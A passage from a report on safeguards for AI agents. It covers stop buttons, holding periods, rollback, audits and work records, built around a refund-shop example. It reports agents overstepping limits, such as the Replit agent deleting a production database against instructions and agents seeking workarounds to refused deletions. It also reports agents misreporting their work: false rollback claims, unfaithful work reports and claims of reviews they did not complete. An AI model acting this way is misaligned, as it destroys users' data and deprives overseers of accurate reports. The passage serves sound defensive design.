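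The last row matters because a plain yes or no is often too narrow. Four of the 12 participants in the Magentic-UI study asked for a third option. Some also found it hard to work out what an agent had done while they were away, and two preferred to answer several questions in one interruption.

Even a reviewer who notices a problem may let it pass. One participant saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website but trusted the result anyway. Refusing should therefore be as easy as approving, and an unanswered request should count as a refusal. The reviewer also needs enough time. If each review takes eight minutes of the clerk's work, for which $4 pays, reviewing all 1,000 daily decisions would take 133 hours, while reviewing only the 24 or so on which the agent and its checker disagree would take about three hours.

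A reviewer who lacks the time or authority to refuse adds little protection but may still take the blame. According to The Next Web, IBM has warned that keeping humans in the loop can amount to "liability laundering".

A reviewer's refusal, like an execution gate's, should include the reason. Brandwine says that an agent looks for another way to delete a database if it is told only that it lacks permission. Explaining that the deletion would disrupt production, and telling the agent to avoid such disruption, worked much better.

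### Stopping an action midway

Users approve an action before it happens, but some errors become visible only once the work has started. Magentic-UI therefore lets users pause the agent at any point, take control of its browser, correct something and let it continue. Experienced Claude Code users seem to supervise similarly. They approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often when something looks unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

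Suppose the refund agent is paying a batch of 100 wrong refunds one at a time, and the clerk notices after 40. To limit the loss to $8,000 instead of $20,000, a stop button has to do more than end the conversation with the model:

1. It blocks any new action by the agent and by any sub-agents it has started.
2. It cancels commands that are waiting in a queue.
3. It withdraws the agent's credentials, so that a program the agent left running can't continue.
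4. It lists which steps are complete, which never started and which have an unknown result.

The second step matters because an agent can issue commands faster than other systems carry them out. Anthropic describes an internal session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. If it hadn't, stopping only the agent might not have stopped the queued deletions.

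The stop button should work outside the model, since an agent that has misunderstood its task may also misunderstand an instruction to stop. If work is dangerous to leave half finished, the button needs the same kind of tested fallback as an execution gate.

A stop button can't help when a single command does all the damage, as at PocketOS. People need to approve such actions beforehand or have a holding period in which to cancel them.

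## Delaying and undoing high-impact actions

A holding period gives people a chance to cancel an action before it takes effect. If nobody does, the organisation needs a way to undo the action or at least offset it.

### How a holding period works

Suppose the shop holds each refund for two days. The process has five steps:

1. **Request.** The agent proposes the refund. The execution gate checks it and puts it in a queue.
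2. **Notice.** A program tells someone who can object what will happen, when, and how to cancel it.
3. **Wait.** The money stays in the shop's account for two days.
4. **Recheck.** The gate applies its rules again, because a clerk may have refunded the same order by phone in the meantime.
5. **Execution.** The gate pays, or drops the refund if the recheck fails.

An action that needs a person's approval doesn't go ahead if nobody responds, whereas an action in a holding period goes ahead when the period ends unless someone stops it. With a holding period, nobody has to spend time on correct refunds, but wrong ones also go out unless somebody notices them.

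Suppose errors come to light at a constant rate, after τ days on average. The chance that an error is still unnoticed after T days is then e^(−T/τ), so a wait of T days gives:

> share of errors caught = 1 − e^(−T/τ)

If τ is two days, a one-day wait catches 39% of errors, a two-day wait 63%, a four-day wait 86% and a six-day wait 95%. Each two-day extension catches 63% of the remaining errors, so it catches fewer than the one before.

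The value of τ depends mostly on how soon someone notices that something is missing. The table covers the case where deleted data becomes unavailable at the start of the wait but the system can still restore it.

| Data deleted by mistake | Average time until someone notices | Caught by a 48-hour wait | Wait that catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database behind a live service | 1 hour | Almost all | 3 hours |
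| Figures for a weekly report | 7 days | 25% | 21 days |
| Archive that someone opens about once a month | 30 days | 6% | 90 days |

The constant rate is a simplification. If a bookkeeper checks the queue only on Saturdays, a two-day wait that starts on Friday lets the bookkeeper catch every error they can recognise, but one that starts on Monday ends before the next check.

A longer wait also delays every correct action. Let p be the probability that an action is wrong, L the loss if it goes ahead, and d the cost of one day's delay. Waiting a little longer pays until the extra errors caught are worth no more than the extra delay:

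> (p × L / τ) × e^(−T/τ) = d

Solving for T gives the best length:

> best wait = τ × ln(p × L / (τ × d))

For a $200 refund with a 1% chance of error, p × L is $2. If a day's delay costs the shop $0.50 in annoyed customers and τ is two days, the best wait is about 1.4 days. If a day's delay costs more than $1, the shop shouldn't hold the refund. For a database deletion with the same p and τ, a possible loss of $1 million and storage costs of $10 a day, the best wait is about 12 days. The best wait grows with the logarithm of L, so doubling L adds only 1.4 days, and even a rough estimate of the loss gives a usable answer.

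### Telling someone who can object

A delay before a high-impact action catches errors only if someone is told that the action is pending. In an extreme example from May 2024, Google Cloud deleted a private cloud (a set of servers reserved for one customer) belonging to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that Google's staff had left one field blank when they set up the servers in early 2023. Nobody knew that the system had then filled in a fixed term of one year, with automatic deletion at the end.

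Google would have notified UniSuper first if UniSuper had requested the deletion, but it sent no notification because the deletion came from the blank field. Restoring service took several days of round-the-clock work. The deletion did not affect UniSuper's backups in Google's separate storage service, and these helped the teams recover quickly.

The shop could make a similar mistake on a smaller scale. In the misreading, the agent approves 100 wrong refunds a day, and someone notices after five days. If the shop holds each refund for two days and a clerk sees the queue, the last 200 wrong refunds are still there when the clerk notices. The formula for a repeated error becomes:

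> damage = wrong actions per day × cost of each × (days to detect + days to stop − days held)

The loss falls from $100,000 to $60,000, and a wait of five days would reduce it to zero. But suppose nobody looks at the queue, and a bookkeeper notices the error only after five days of strange payments on the bank statement. The first payment now leaves two days later, so the bookkeeper also notices two days later. By then 500 wrong refunds have gone out, and the loss is $100,000 again.

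The notice also has to reach someone with a reason to object. A customer who is about to receive $200 by mistake probably won't complain, so the shop should notify its accounts department. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer is the right person to notify.

### Railway's 48 hours

On April 13, 2026, eleven days before an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database, another Railway customer lost data through the same API command. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes a database that wouldn't start because two volumes were attached at the same location. antjanlaban deleted one to resolve the conflict, but it held the production data. A Railway employee replied that the dashboard queues a deletion and emails the customer a link to restore the volume, whereas the API "bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately". The post doesn't mention an AI agent, and the flaw in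 the API left people as exposed to this mistake as agents.

After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the dashboard's 48-hour wait to every deletion through the API and also delayed the deletion of the volume's backups. Abdelwahab sums up the company's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". PocketOS's founder raised the alarm within ten minutes, so a 48-hour wait would have left ample time to stop the deletion.

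The new rule also doesn't depend on recognising an agent. It delays all deletions, so it doesn't matter that the API can't easily distinguish commands sent by a person, a script or a model. The delay itself needs protection, however, because an agent determined to finish its task might shorten it if the credential used for deletions allowed that.

### Encryption keys and suspicious payments

AWS makes customers wait before they can destroy an encryption key, because nobody can read the data it encrypts without it. According to AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion*, the wait is 30 days by default, and customers can choose any length from 7 to 30 days. They can cancel the deletion any time before the wait ends.

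An AWS KMS key stops working as soon as its deletion is scheduled, so the waiting period can reveal forgotten programs that still need it. Such a program fails the next time it tries to use the key. AWS's *Create an alarm that detects use of a KMS key pending deletion* describes how to have each failed attempt send a notification, so that the customer can reconsider before the key is deleted. A month without alarms doesn't prove that nobody needs the key, though. AWS notes that scheduling the deletion may not immediately affect data keys, which the main key protects, so a program that unlocked its data key earlier may keep running without raising an alarm.

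British banks use a more selective delay. A payment normally has to reach the recipient's account by the end of the next business day. Since October 30, 2024, banks and other payment providers have been able to add up to 72 hours, according to HM Treasury, the finance ministry. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) explains that the provider must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day, and it may delay the payment only as long as it needs to make enquiries with the customer or a relevant third party. The rules also specify how the provider tells the payer, according to FIN's *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024).

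| | Railway | AWS | British payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What waits | Every volume deletion | Every deletion of an encryption key | Only payments that the provider suspects |
| How long | 48 hours | 7 to 30 days | Up to 72 hours beyond the normal deadline |
| What can reveal an error | The customer misses the data | A program tries to use the key | The provider questions the payer |

The British rule does not delay ordinary payments, but it can catch only errors that look suspicious. The shop's wrong refunds looked normal, so a similar rule would have let them through. Delaying every action is safer when the actions are rare and destructive, such as deleting a database.

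### Ways to undo an action

An organisation that has let a wrong action through has four main ways to repair it.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The system copies its whole state and can later return to the copy | It also discards all the correct work since the copy |
| Transaction log | The system records the old and new value at each change, and can reverse the changes from the latest backwards | It covers only changes made through that system |
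| Staged change | The agent works on a private copy, which the organisation then applies or throws away | It can't help once someone has applied the change |
| Compensating action | A new action offsets the old one | It can cost money, leave traces or fail |

Railway's dashboard, for example, stages changes. A customer can add a service or remove a database, then review all the changes together and discard some before any take effect.

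Compensating actions are the usual choice when a task involves systems run by different companies, because no company can restore another's system. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a method for this, called a saga, in 1987. Engineers divide a long job into steps and define a compensating step for each. If one step fails, a program runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order (*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model*, 2026).

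In the shop, a saga for exchanging a coat could have these steps:

| Step | Compensation |
|---|---|
| 1. Reserve the new coat | Release it |
| 2. Charge the customer the $30 difference in price | Refund $30 |
| 3. Book a courier | Cancel the courier |

If the courier booking fails, the program first refunds the $30 and then releases the coat. If it released the coat first, a failure before the refund could leave the customer paying for a coat that the shop has sold to someone else. The customer's bank statement will still show a charge and a refund, so the saga offsets the charge without erasing it.

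*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a program that first retries a failed step if the error looks temporary, then asks the language model for an alternative, and compensates only if both fail. The program undoes later steps before the ones they depend on, and gives the model a report to replan from. But according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a retry is safe only if the first attempt never ran, if repeating it changes nothing, or if the receiving system discards duplicates.

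One task often needs several of these methods, because an agent may edit files, change a database and call an outside service. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each task an identifier that accompanies every tool call. To abort a task, a program would look up every call with that identifier, restore snapshots in systems that keep versions, and run compensating actions in the others.

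### Agents that can go back

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, tested a system that lets agents return to an earlier point in their work. It saves the agent's conversation and working files at each decision. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier point and write itself a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the conversation and files from that point and adds the note.

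The study used 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. Whenever an agent submitted its work, a program identified the first requirement the work did not meet. A run failed after five consecutive submissions missed the same requirement.

| What the agent does after a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continues from where it is | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Continues, with a small model reviewing every action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
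| Starts again with notes on past failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Can return to any earlier point | 87.8% | 51.2% |

In one task, the agent had to repair a program and list a set of image files, six of them deliberately damaged, without changing any of the images. It ran a tool with the wrong setting, and the tool overwrote the six damaged files. An agent that could only continue could not recreate the exact originals. An agent that started again recovered them each time, but also lost its repairs to the program, and failed after 26 restarts. The agent with AgentRewind went back to the point before it ran the tool, kept its repairs and completed the task.

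Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had already failed and let the agent try again from the same state. It completed 30% of them when it could go back and 8% when it could only continue, so most still failed even with rollback.

Their tests of partial versions show what a rollback has to include. GPT-5.4 completed 87.8% of the tasks with the full system, but only 43.9% when the system restored the conversation and not the files. That is worse than having no rollback, presumably because the agent remembered a state of the files that no longer existed. Without the notes, success was 51.2%, also below the no-rollback level, probably because the agent had no memory of its failed attempt and repeated it.

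The tasks somewhat favoured rollback because many involved operations that ordinary tools can't reverse. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tasks, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. In both tests, a program also notified the agent that its work was wrong, which wouldn't happen with the misread returns policy.

*Cordon*, a system by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), keeps an agent's changes provisional until the task is finished. File changes go to a private copy, while emails and other outside actions wait in an outbox. At the end, a program checks the whole task, then either applies the changes and sends the messages or discards everything.

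The researchers ran five scripted failures three times each and compared Cordon with Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code.

| Method | Median time to roll back | Typical number of leftover differences | Runs that could continue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4 milliseconds | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 11 milliseconds | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 22 milliseconds | 0 | 12 of 15 |

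Git restores the files it tracks, but the failed step had also created untracked files. Cleaning those up helped in most cases, but not when the step had changed file permissions that Git doesn't record. A rollback command can therefore succeed and still leave a state in which work can't continue.

Rolling back takes very little time because Cordon does most of the preparation in advance. Excluding the time people took to approve actions, its bookkeeping made up 22% to 23% of the running time on 45 tasks that each contained a risky action. When approval time was included and every risky action was approved, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6. Cordon also copies the working files before it runs a command, so large projects start more slowly. On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

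Results like these are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, notes that database engineers routinely measure how long a recovery takes and how much recent work it loses. Researchers studying agent memory had not adopted these measures, and the survey concludes that they can't tell whether their designs work under realistic faults.

### How undoing can go wrong

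A rollback can cause a new error if it restores the agent's memory but not the outside world. Suppose the agent pays a $200 refund, gets stuck on the confirmation and returns to the point before the payment. The restored conversation has no record of the refund, so the agent pays it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of five agent frameworks that demonstrated such a double payment. The record of outside actions therefore has to survive the rollback. The shop's execution gate keeps its own record, so it would block the second payment.

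Undoing one step can also damage later steps that rely on it. If the shop reverses a mistaken "coat returned" entry after selling the coat to another customer, its records no longer show a coat available for that customer's order. *DART* (2026) concludes that saved checkpoints aren't enough in such cases, and that a system needs an explicit rule for when it may return to one. When several agents are working, undoing one agent's changes must not erase another's. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that compensating for one agent's changes may then require coordination with the other agents.

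Finally, the compensation itself can fail. A bank may reject the corrective payment, or a customer may not pay the bill for a mistaken refund. A program that runs compensations should report which ones succeeded, so that a person can deal with the others.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

An action's safeguards should depend on what can be done about it afterwards.

| Class | What is possible afterwards | Examples | Suitable safeguard |
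|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The system can restore the earlier state | Editing a file that has a snapshot, changing a logged database entry | Run it immediately and keep the snapshot or log |
| Compensable | A later action can offset most of the harm | Charging a card, booking a hotel with a cancellation fee | Run it only if a tested compensation exists |
| Irreversible | No later action restores what was lost | Sending a message, leaking a secret, deleting the only copy of a file | Hold it until the checks are complete |

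A sent message stays in the last group because nobody can remove what the reader has learned. A correction may help, but the reader may already have acted on the first version or forwarded it. Replacing a leaked password prevents further use but doesn't reverse what someone has already done with it, and a leaked medical record can't be replaced.

An action's class can change with time and circumstances. A refund is reversible while it sits in the queue and compensable once the bank has paid it, but if the customer then disappears, the loss is permanent. Deleting a database is reversible for 48 hours on Railway and irreversible wherever no backup exists. A holding period keeps an action reversible for a little longer.

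*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built around a similar classification. When an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation, Atomix makes the bookings immediately but holds the email. If the flight falls through, it cancels the other bookings and discards the email. How long it holds the email depends on the work rather than on a fixed time limit.

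The test used 500 emails that agents should not have sent, for example because a later step failed, timed out or revealed outdated information.

| Method | Wrong emails sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating actions | 400 |
| Return to a checkpoint and try again | 200 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly classified | 300 |
| Atomix, with email classified as irreversible | 0 |

All the methods delivered another 500 emails that agents should have sent. Compensation did badly because an agent can't unsend an email the way it can cancel a booking. Two other methods that held the emails back also sent none of the wrong ones, so the result supports holding irreversible actions in general, not Atomix in particular. People assign the labels when they connect a tool, and the fourth row shows that one wrong label removed most of the protection.

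Systems that hold actions still need a way to recover from failures. In another test, each tool call had a 30% chance of failing during simulated customer-service work. Agents with Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leftover or duplicate effects, and agents that returned to checkpoints finished 16 (53%). Agents using six other methods, including compensation alone, finished 0% to 7%. Real tools fail far less often, so the figures are useful for comparing the methods but not for predicting success rates.

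Some irreversible actions can't wait until the end of a task. For example, an agent that needs a customer's answer to continue has to send the question mid-task. If a task ends with two held emails, the first may be sent and the second may fail. Atomix then retries a limited number of times and records which email was sent, but it can't unsend the first.

### When waiting is the danger

Holding periods work only when doing nothing is safe for a while. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its software, by design, delayed braking for one second. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

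| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detected the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | 44–45 mph | The software switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her earlier positions at each switch |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | The software recognised an emergency and began to suppress braking |
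| 0.2 | 41 mph | The suppression ended, an alarm sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator took the steering wheel |

Uber had added the one-second delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried about false alarms. A car that brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there can also cause an accident. During the delay, the software was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over.

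But the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began, and the car travelled about 19 metres during the delay. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down until about a second before the impact. The delay therefore had the same flaw as UniSuper's one-year term, since the only person who could have stepped in wasn't told about it.

The delay was only one of several failures. Braking 1.2 seconds before impact could not have prevented the collision within the limits Uber had set for the software. It could have reduced the speed of the impact, but Uber did not allow the software to brake hard just for that purpose. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, which might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, according to Volvo's simulations.

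The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system that still makes many errors. But it criticized the delay for removing layers of protection, particularly when combined with the rule against braking to soften a crash. Uber later phased out the delay and allowed the car to brake even when it could no longer avoid a collision.

Whether to wait depends on comparing the two kinds of harm. Let p be the probability that an alarm is false, L the harm of acting on a false alarm, and D the harm of responding late to a real one. If the wait would reveal every false alarm, it is worthwhile when:

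> p × L > (1 − p) × D

If braking late for a real hazard does 1,000 times as much harm as braking unnecessarily, waiting makes sense only if false alarms outnumber real hazards by more than 1,000 to one. For a database deletion, the imbalance is usually reversed, because deleting a day late does little harm but deleting the wrong database can ruin a company.

A designer also has options between full action and none. Uber's software had a milder response, which was to slow the car gradually and sound an alarm, but it began this only 0.2 seconds before the impact. It could have started both at the first sign of danger and stopped if there turned out to be none.

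### Urgent cases, overrides and queues

Urgent actions can often be split in the same way, into a reversible step that happens immediately and an irreversible one that waits. When a customer deletes an AWS encryption key because it may have leaked, AWS disables the key at once but waits 7 to 30 days to destroy it. If the shop's agent accidentally publishes a file of customer records, the shop should take the page offline within minutes but can wait to delete the file until someone has confirmed that another copy exists.

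Where no such split is possible, people need an emergency override. A customer who has to pay rent today may need a refund before the two days are up. The override should come from a person, not from the agent whose action is waiting. It should release only one named action, because a switch that turns off all waits would also release any errors in the queue. It should also record who used it and why. The shop should count its overrides, because a wait that staff skip every day either lasts too long or covers the wrong actions.

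Holding periods also create queues. The average number of actions waiting is:

> actions waiting = actions per day × days held

If the shop approves 500 refunds a day and holds each for two days, 1,000 refunds worth $200,000 are always waiting. Holding each for six days raises this to 3,000 refunds worth $600,000. No clerk can read that many notices, so a daily summary is more useful. A line such as "120 refunds on sale items, usually 20" would reveal the misreading on its first day.

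Computer systems have a similar problem when agents wait for each other. In a version of Atomix that made all agents share a single queue, the average task waited 0.6 seconds with 16 agents and 2.4 seconds with 64. With a separate queue for each resource, agents using different resources didn't wait. Mohammadi and colleagues note that an agent that hangs can still hold up others that need the same resource until it times out.

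The simplest way to shorten a queue is to hold fewer actions. If the shop held only refunds above $500, and one refund in 20 were that large, about 50 would be waiting instead of 1,000. But the $200 refunds caused by the misreading would go out immediately, and the shop would have to rely on its cap for sale items to limit the loss.

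## Making errors visible

Caps, holding periods and stop buttons limit the damage from an error, but the error continues until somebody notices it. In the refund shop, the misreading of the returns policy causes another 100 wrong refunds every day it goes unnoticed.

### Why a model's errors raise no alarm

A program that crashes usually leaves an error message, but when the refund agent misreads the policy, it still produces a real order number, a plausible amount and a permitted reason, so the payment goes through like any other. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a failure that Microsoft's AI Red Team catalogued, in which a user asks an agent to "get rid of" one record and the agent deletes the entire table. This produces no error message either, because deleting a table is a valid command.

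Agents also guess when they lack information. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that an agent typically goes ahead without logging what it didn't know or what it assumed. At PocketOS, the only evidence of the agent's guess was the explanation it wrote after the deletion.

The agent usually writes the report on its own work, and a developer who has delegated a task may read only that report. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 such reports with the records of what the agents had done. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. The reports came from developers who publish their agent sessions, so the share may differ inside companies.

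The researchers also classified 339 claims that users challenged and agents then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Some claims fit more than one category.

| Kind of claim | Share | Example | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69% | A repair "ensures tables exist" in a database | The repair code skipped every command, because each began with a comment |
| Misreported observation | 13% | The number of pending tasks rose from 6 to 14 | Six old tasks and four new ones |
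| Faulty explanation | 12% | A tool doesn't print its closing message in trial runs | A trial run that printed the message |
| Misattributed evidence | 8% | The new version is "deployed and healthy" | The health check referred to an older version |

Such claims often appeared alongside real edits and passing tests, which made them harder to doubt. One agent cut a code checker's output to a single line and told the user that everything was clean. The line gave the number of files checked and listed no fixes, but it showed only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error. After a user challenged a claim, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more user messages.

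### Claims of work that the agent did not do

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs. They then checked the transcripts to see which files the agent had seen. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even so, the agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), although all the files fitted into each model's working memory.

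Agents explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those 774 runs and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%. They disclosed the gap in only 19.6%, even though the prompt included a request to report how they scoped the review.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had seen part of every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their readers knew the review was incomplete. Smyth and colleagues chose tasks that demand thorough reading, so the rates don't apply to ordinary jobs.

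They suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, but they didn't test this. OpenAI has blamed such rewards for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports a related problem. The two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) notes that Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its rate of omissions in ordinary use could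 differ.

Adding instructions is an easy improvement, but asking the agent to describe the scope of its review didn't prevent misleading reports in Smyth and colleagues' test. A missing file normally causes a tool call to fail, and the log records the failure. A program can therefore attach a list of failed calls to every report, whatever the agent writes.

### Replit, July 2025

A false report can also mislead people as they try to recover from an error. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building a web app with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. The agent deleted the app's production database, although Lemkin had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

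In posts from July 18, reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him it had destroyed every version of the data and that Replit's rollback didn't cover databases. He then discovered that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work". Replit stated in its quick-start guide, quoted by The Stack, that a rollback also reverses database changes.

Accounts differ on who restored the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while an article quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Both accounts are consistent with Lemkin's post if he used Replit's rollback himself.

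The agent's mistake also appeared in the press. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* says Lemkin had "no ability to roll back the changes". It also quotes a post from July 20, two days after Lemkin's correction, and reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups.

Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the rollback, according to Fortune. Either way, a user who can see the available backups doesn't need to ask the agent. Replit's documentation now describes a list of daily backups, each with a button to restore it. Masad also announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from production ones, which makes a similar deletion less likely.

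### What to record, and where to read it

A usable record lets someone check a decision without trusting the agent's account of it. For one refund, it could contain:

| Entry | In the shop | What a clerk can check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The customer's message, the order and the version of the returns policy | Whether the agent had the right information |
| Assumptions | "The customer has two orders, and I chose the later one" | Whether the agent guessed |
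| Proposed action | Refund $200 on order 48213 because the coat arrived damaged | Whether the decision follows from the inputs |
| Permission used | The refund token issued for this task | Whether the agent used access it found elsewhere |
| Resulting state | The bank's entry for the payment | Whether the refund went out, and only once |
| Evidence for each claim | The sentence in which the customer describes the damage | Whether the customer really reported damage |

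The last entry can expose an error that the execution gate misses. If the agent has mistaken a complaint about the coat's colour for a report of damage, a clerk can see the mistake by reading the quoted sentence.

The agent has to supply its assumptions and reasons, but a program should record the rest. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's design also captures some of the assumptions, because it records what was missing at each pause, what the system did about it and how that turned out.

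The program should read the resulting state from the affected system. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent merged two sets of code changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done." The user noticed only because the original page still showed conflicts. A program could have checked that page before the agent's report went out.

The reading must also be of the right object. The health check behind "deployed and healthy" was real, but it was for an older version of the software, so a record of the resulting state needs to include a version or transaction number and a time. The shop's program would use its own read-only login to look up the payment at the bank by proposal number.

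Yang and colleagues recommend that an agent reporting success state what it checked, under which conditions, which record supports the claim and what remains unchecked. In one case, an agent tested a plugin with a simulated client and reported that it should "start normally", but the user's next attempt hung. A better report would have given the test result and said that nobody had yet tried the plugin in the real program. When agents pass work to each other, separating what was checked from what wasn't also stops a later agent from treating an untested claim as a fact, much as Xie and colleagues' tracing layer does for messages. Yang and colleagues have not tested whether such reports improve people's decisions.

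A model can also check a report against the log before anyone reads the report. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra with a checklist. It flagged 87% of unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. When the same model was asked to look for unfaithful claims without the checklist, it flagged 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. Neither version can check a claim if the relevant evidence was never logged.

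### Checks that do not rely on the agent's log

When an agent misreads a refund claim, every log entry about it can still be accurate. The log might correctly show that the customer returned a sale coat, the agent approved the claim, and the bank paid $200. To find the error, the shop has to compare the agent's decision with something outside the log.

| Check | In the shop | Does it reveal the misreading? |
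|---|---|---|
| Totals | Compare approved refunds, bank payments and returned coats | No, because the customers really did return the coats |
| Expected rates | Compare today's refunds on sale items with the usual number | Yes, there are 120 instead of about 20 |
| Known test cases | Have the agent decide 50 invented claims each morning, with payment switched off | Only if one concerns an undamaged sale item |
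| Random audit | Have a clerk decide 20 randomly chosen claims again | Probably on the first day |

Checks on totals are still worthwhile because they reveal other errors, such as a double payment or a coat that never arrived.

Like caps, expected rates work best for narrow categories. The misreading raises approved refunds from about 500 to 600 a day. If each of the 1,000 claims has an even chance of approval, the daily total typically varies by about 16, so the increase is six times the normal variation. Approved refunds for sale items normally vary by about 4.5 a day, so the same increase is 22 times their normal variation. Real totals vary more, which could hide the increase in the overall total but is unlikely to hide it in sale items. The shop should also compare each day with a fixed period it has checked. If it uses the previous week instead, a misreading that lasts a week becomes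 part of the normal rate.

Known test cases need testing too. Before Smyth and colleagues used their planted defects, they confirmed that a model given only the relevant files could find each one, and that it no longer reported the defect after they removed it. The shop could write similar pairs of claims, such as a refund claim for a damaged sale coat, which should pass, and the same claim without the damage, which should fail. If the agent gives both the same answer, it is overlooking the damage.

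### The arithmetic of random audits

A random audit can find errors that nobody thought to write a test for. If an error affects a share q of decisions and a clerk checks n of them, then:

> chance of seeing at least one case = 1 − (1 − q)^n

The misread clause affects 100 of the shop's 1,000 daily decisions, or 10%.

| Decisions audited per day | Error affects 10% of decisions | Error affects 1% | Error affects 0.1% |
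|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 18% | 2% |
| 30 | 96% | 26% | 3% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 63% | 10% |

These figures hold only if the clerk recognises every error. If the clerk recognises only 80% of them, the chance of finding the misreading in a day falls from 88% to 81% with 20 audits, and from 96% to 92% with 30.

A rarer error takes longer to find, but it also does less damage each day, and the two effects cancel out:

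> average wrong decisions until an audit finds one = decisions per day / audits per day

If the clerk audits 20 of each day's 1,000 decisions, each wrong refund has a 1 in 50 chance of being audited. On average, the agent therefore makes 50 wrong refunds of a given kind before the clerk sees one, whether that takes half a day or several months. At $200 each, they cost $10,000. With 30 audits a day, the average falls to about 33 refunds, or $6,700. This assumes that the clerk checks each sampled decision immediately. If the clerk waits until evening, the rest of that day's errors also go through.

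The sample has to come from all decisions, not just those the agent was unsure about, because the agent was confident about the misread refunds.

One wrong refund in the sample doesn't prove that something new has gone wrong, because the agent's ordinary 1% error rate will produce at least one on 18% of normal days. When the clerk finds one, they should look up similar cases. A search for the day's other refunds on sale items would reveal the misreading within minutes.

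### Finding the step that caused a failure

Once someone knows that a job has failed, the log should help them find the cause. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether models can find the cause from the log. It contains 184 logs of failed jobs by teams of agents. The agents ran on GPT-4o, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). Each log has a label identifying the decisive error, the earliest mistake that caused the failure.

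Agent accuracy is the share of logs for which a method names the agent that made the mistake, and step accuracy is the share for which it names the exact step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that agent accuracy is the coarser measure. An agent may act many times in one log, so a method can name the right agent but the wrong step.

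In step-by-step reading, a method from the 2025 study, a model reads the log one step at a time. *DeFA* (2026) reports new results for this method. The ranges cover three underlying models.

| What the method identified | Share of the 184 logs |
|---|---|
| The right agent | 41–47% |
| The exact step | 22–27% |
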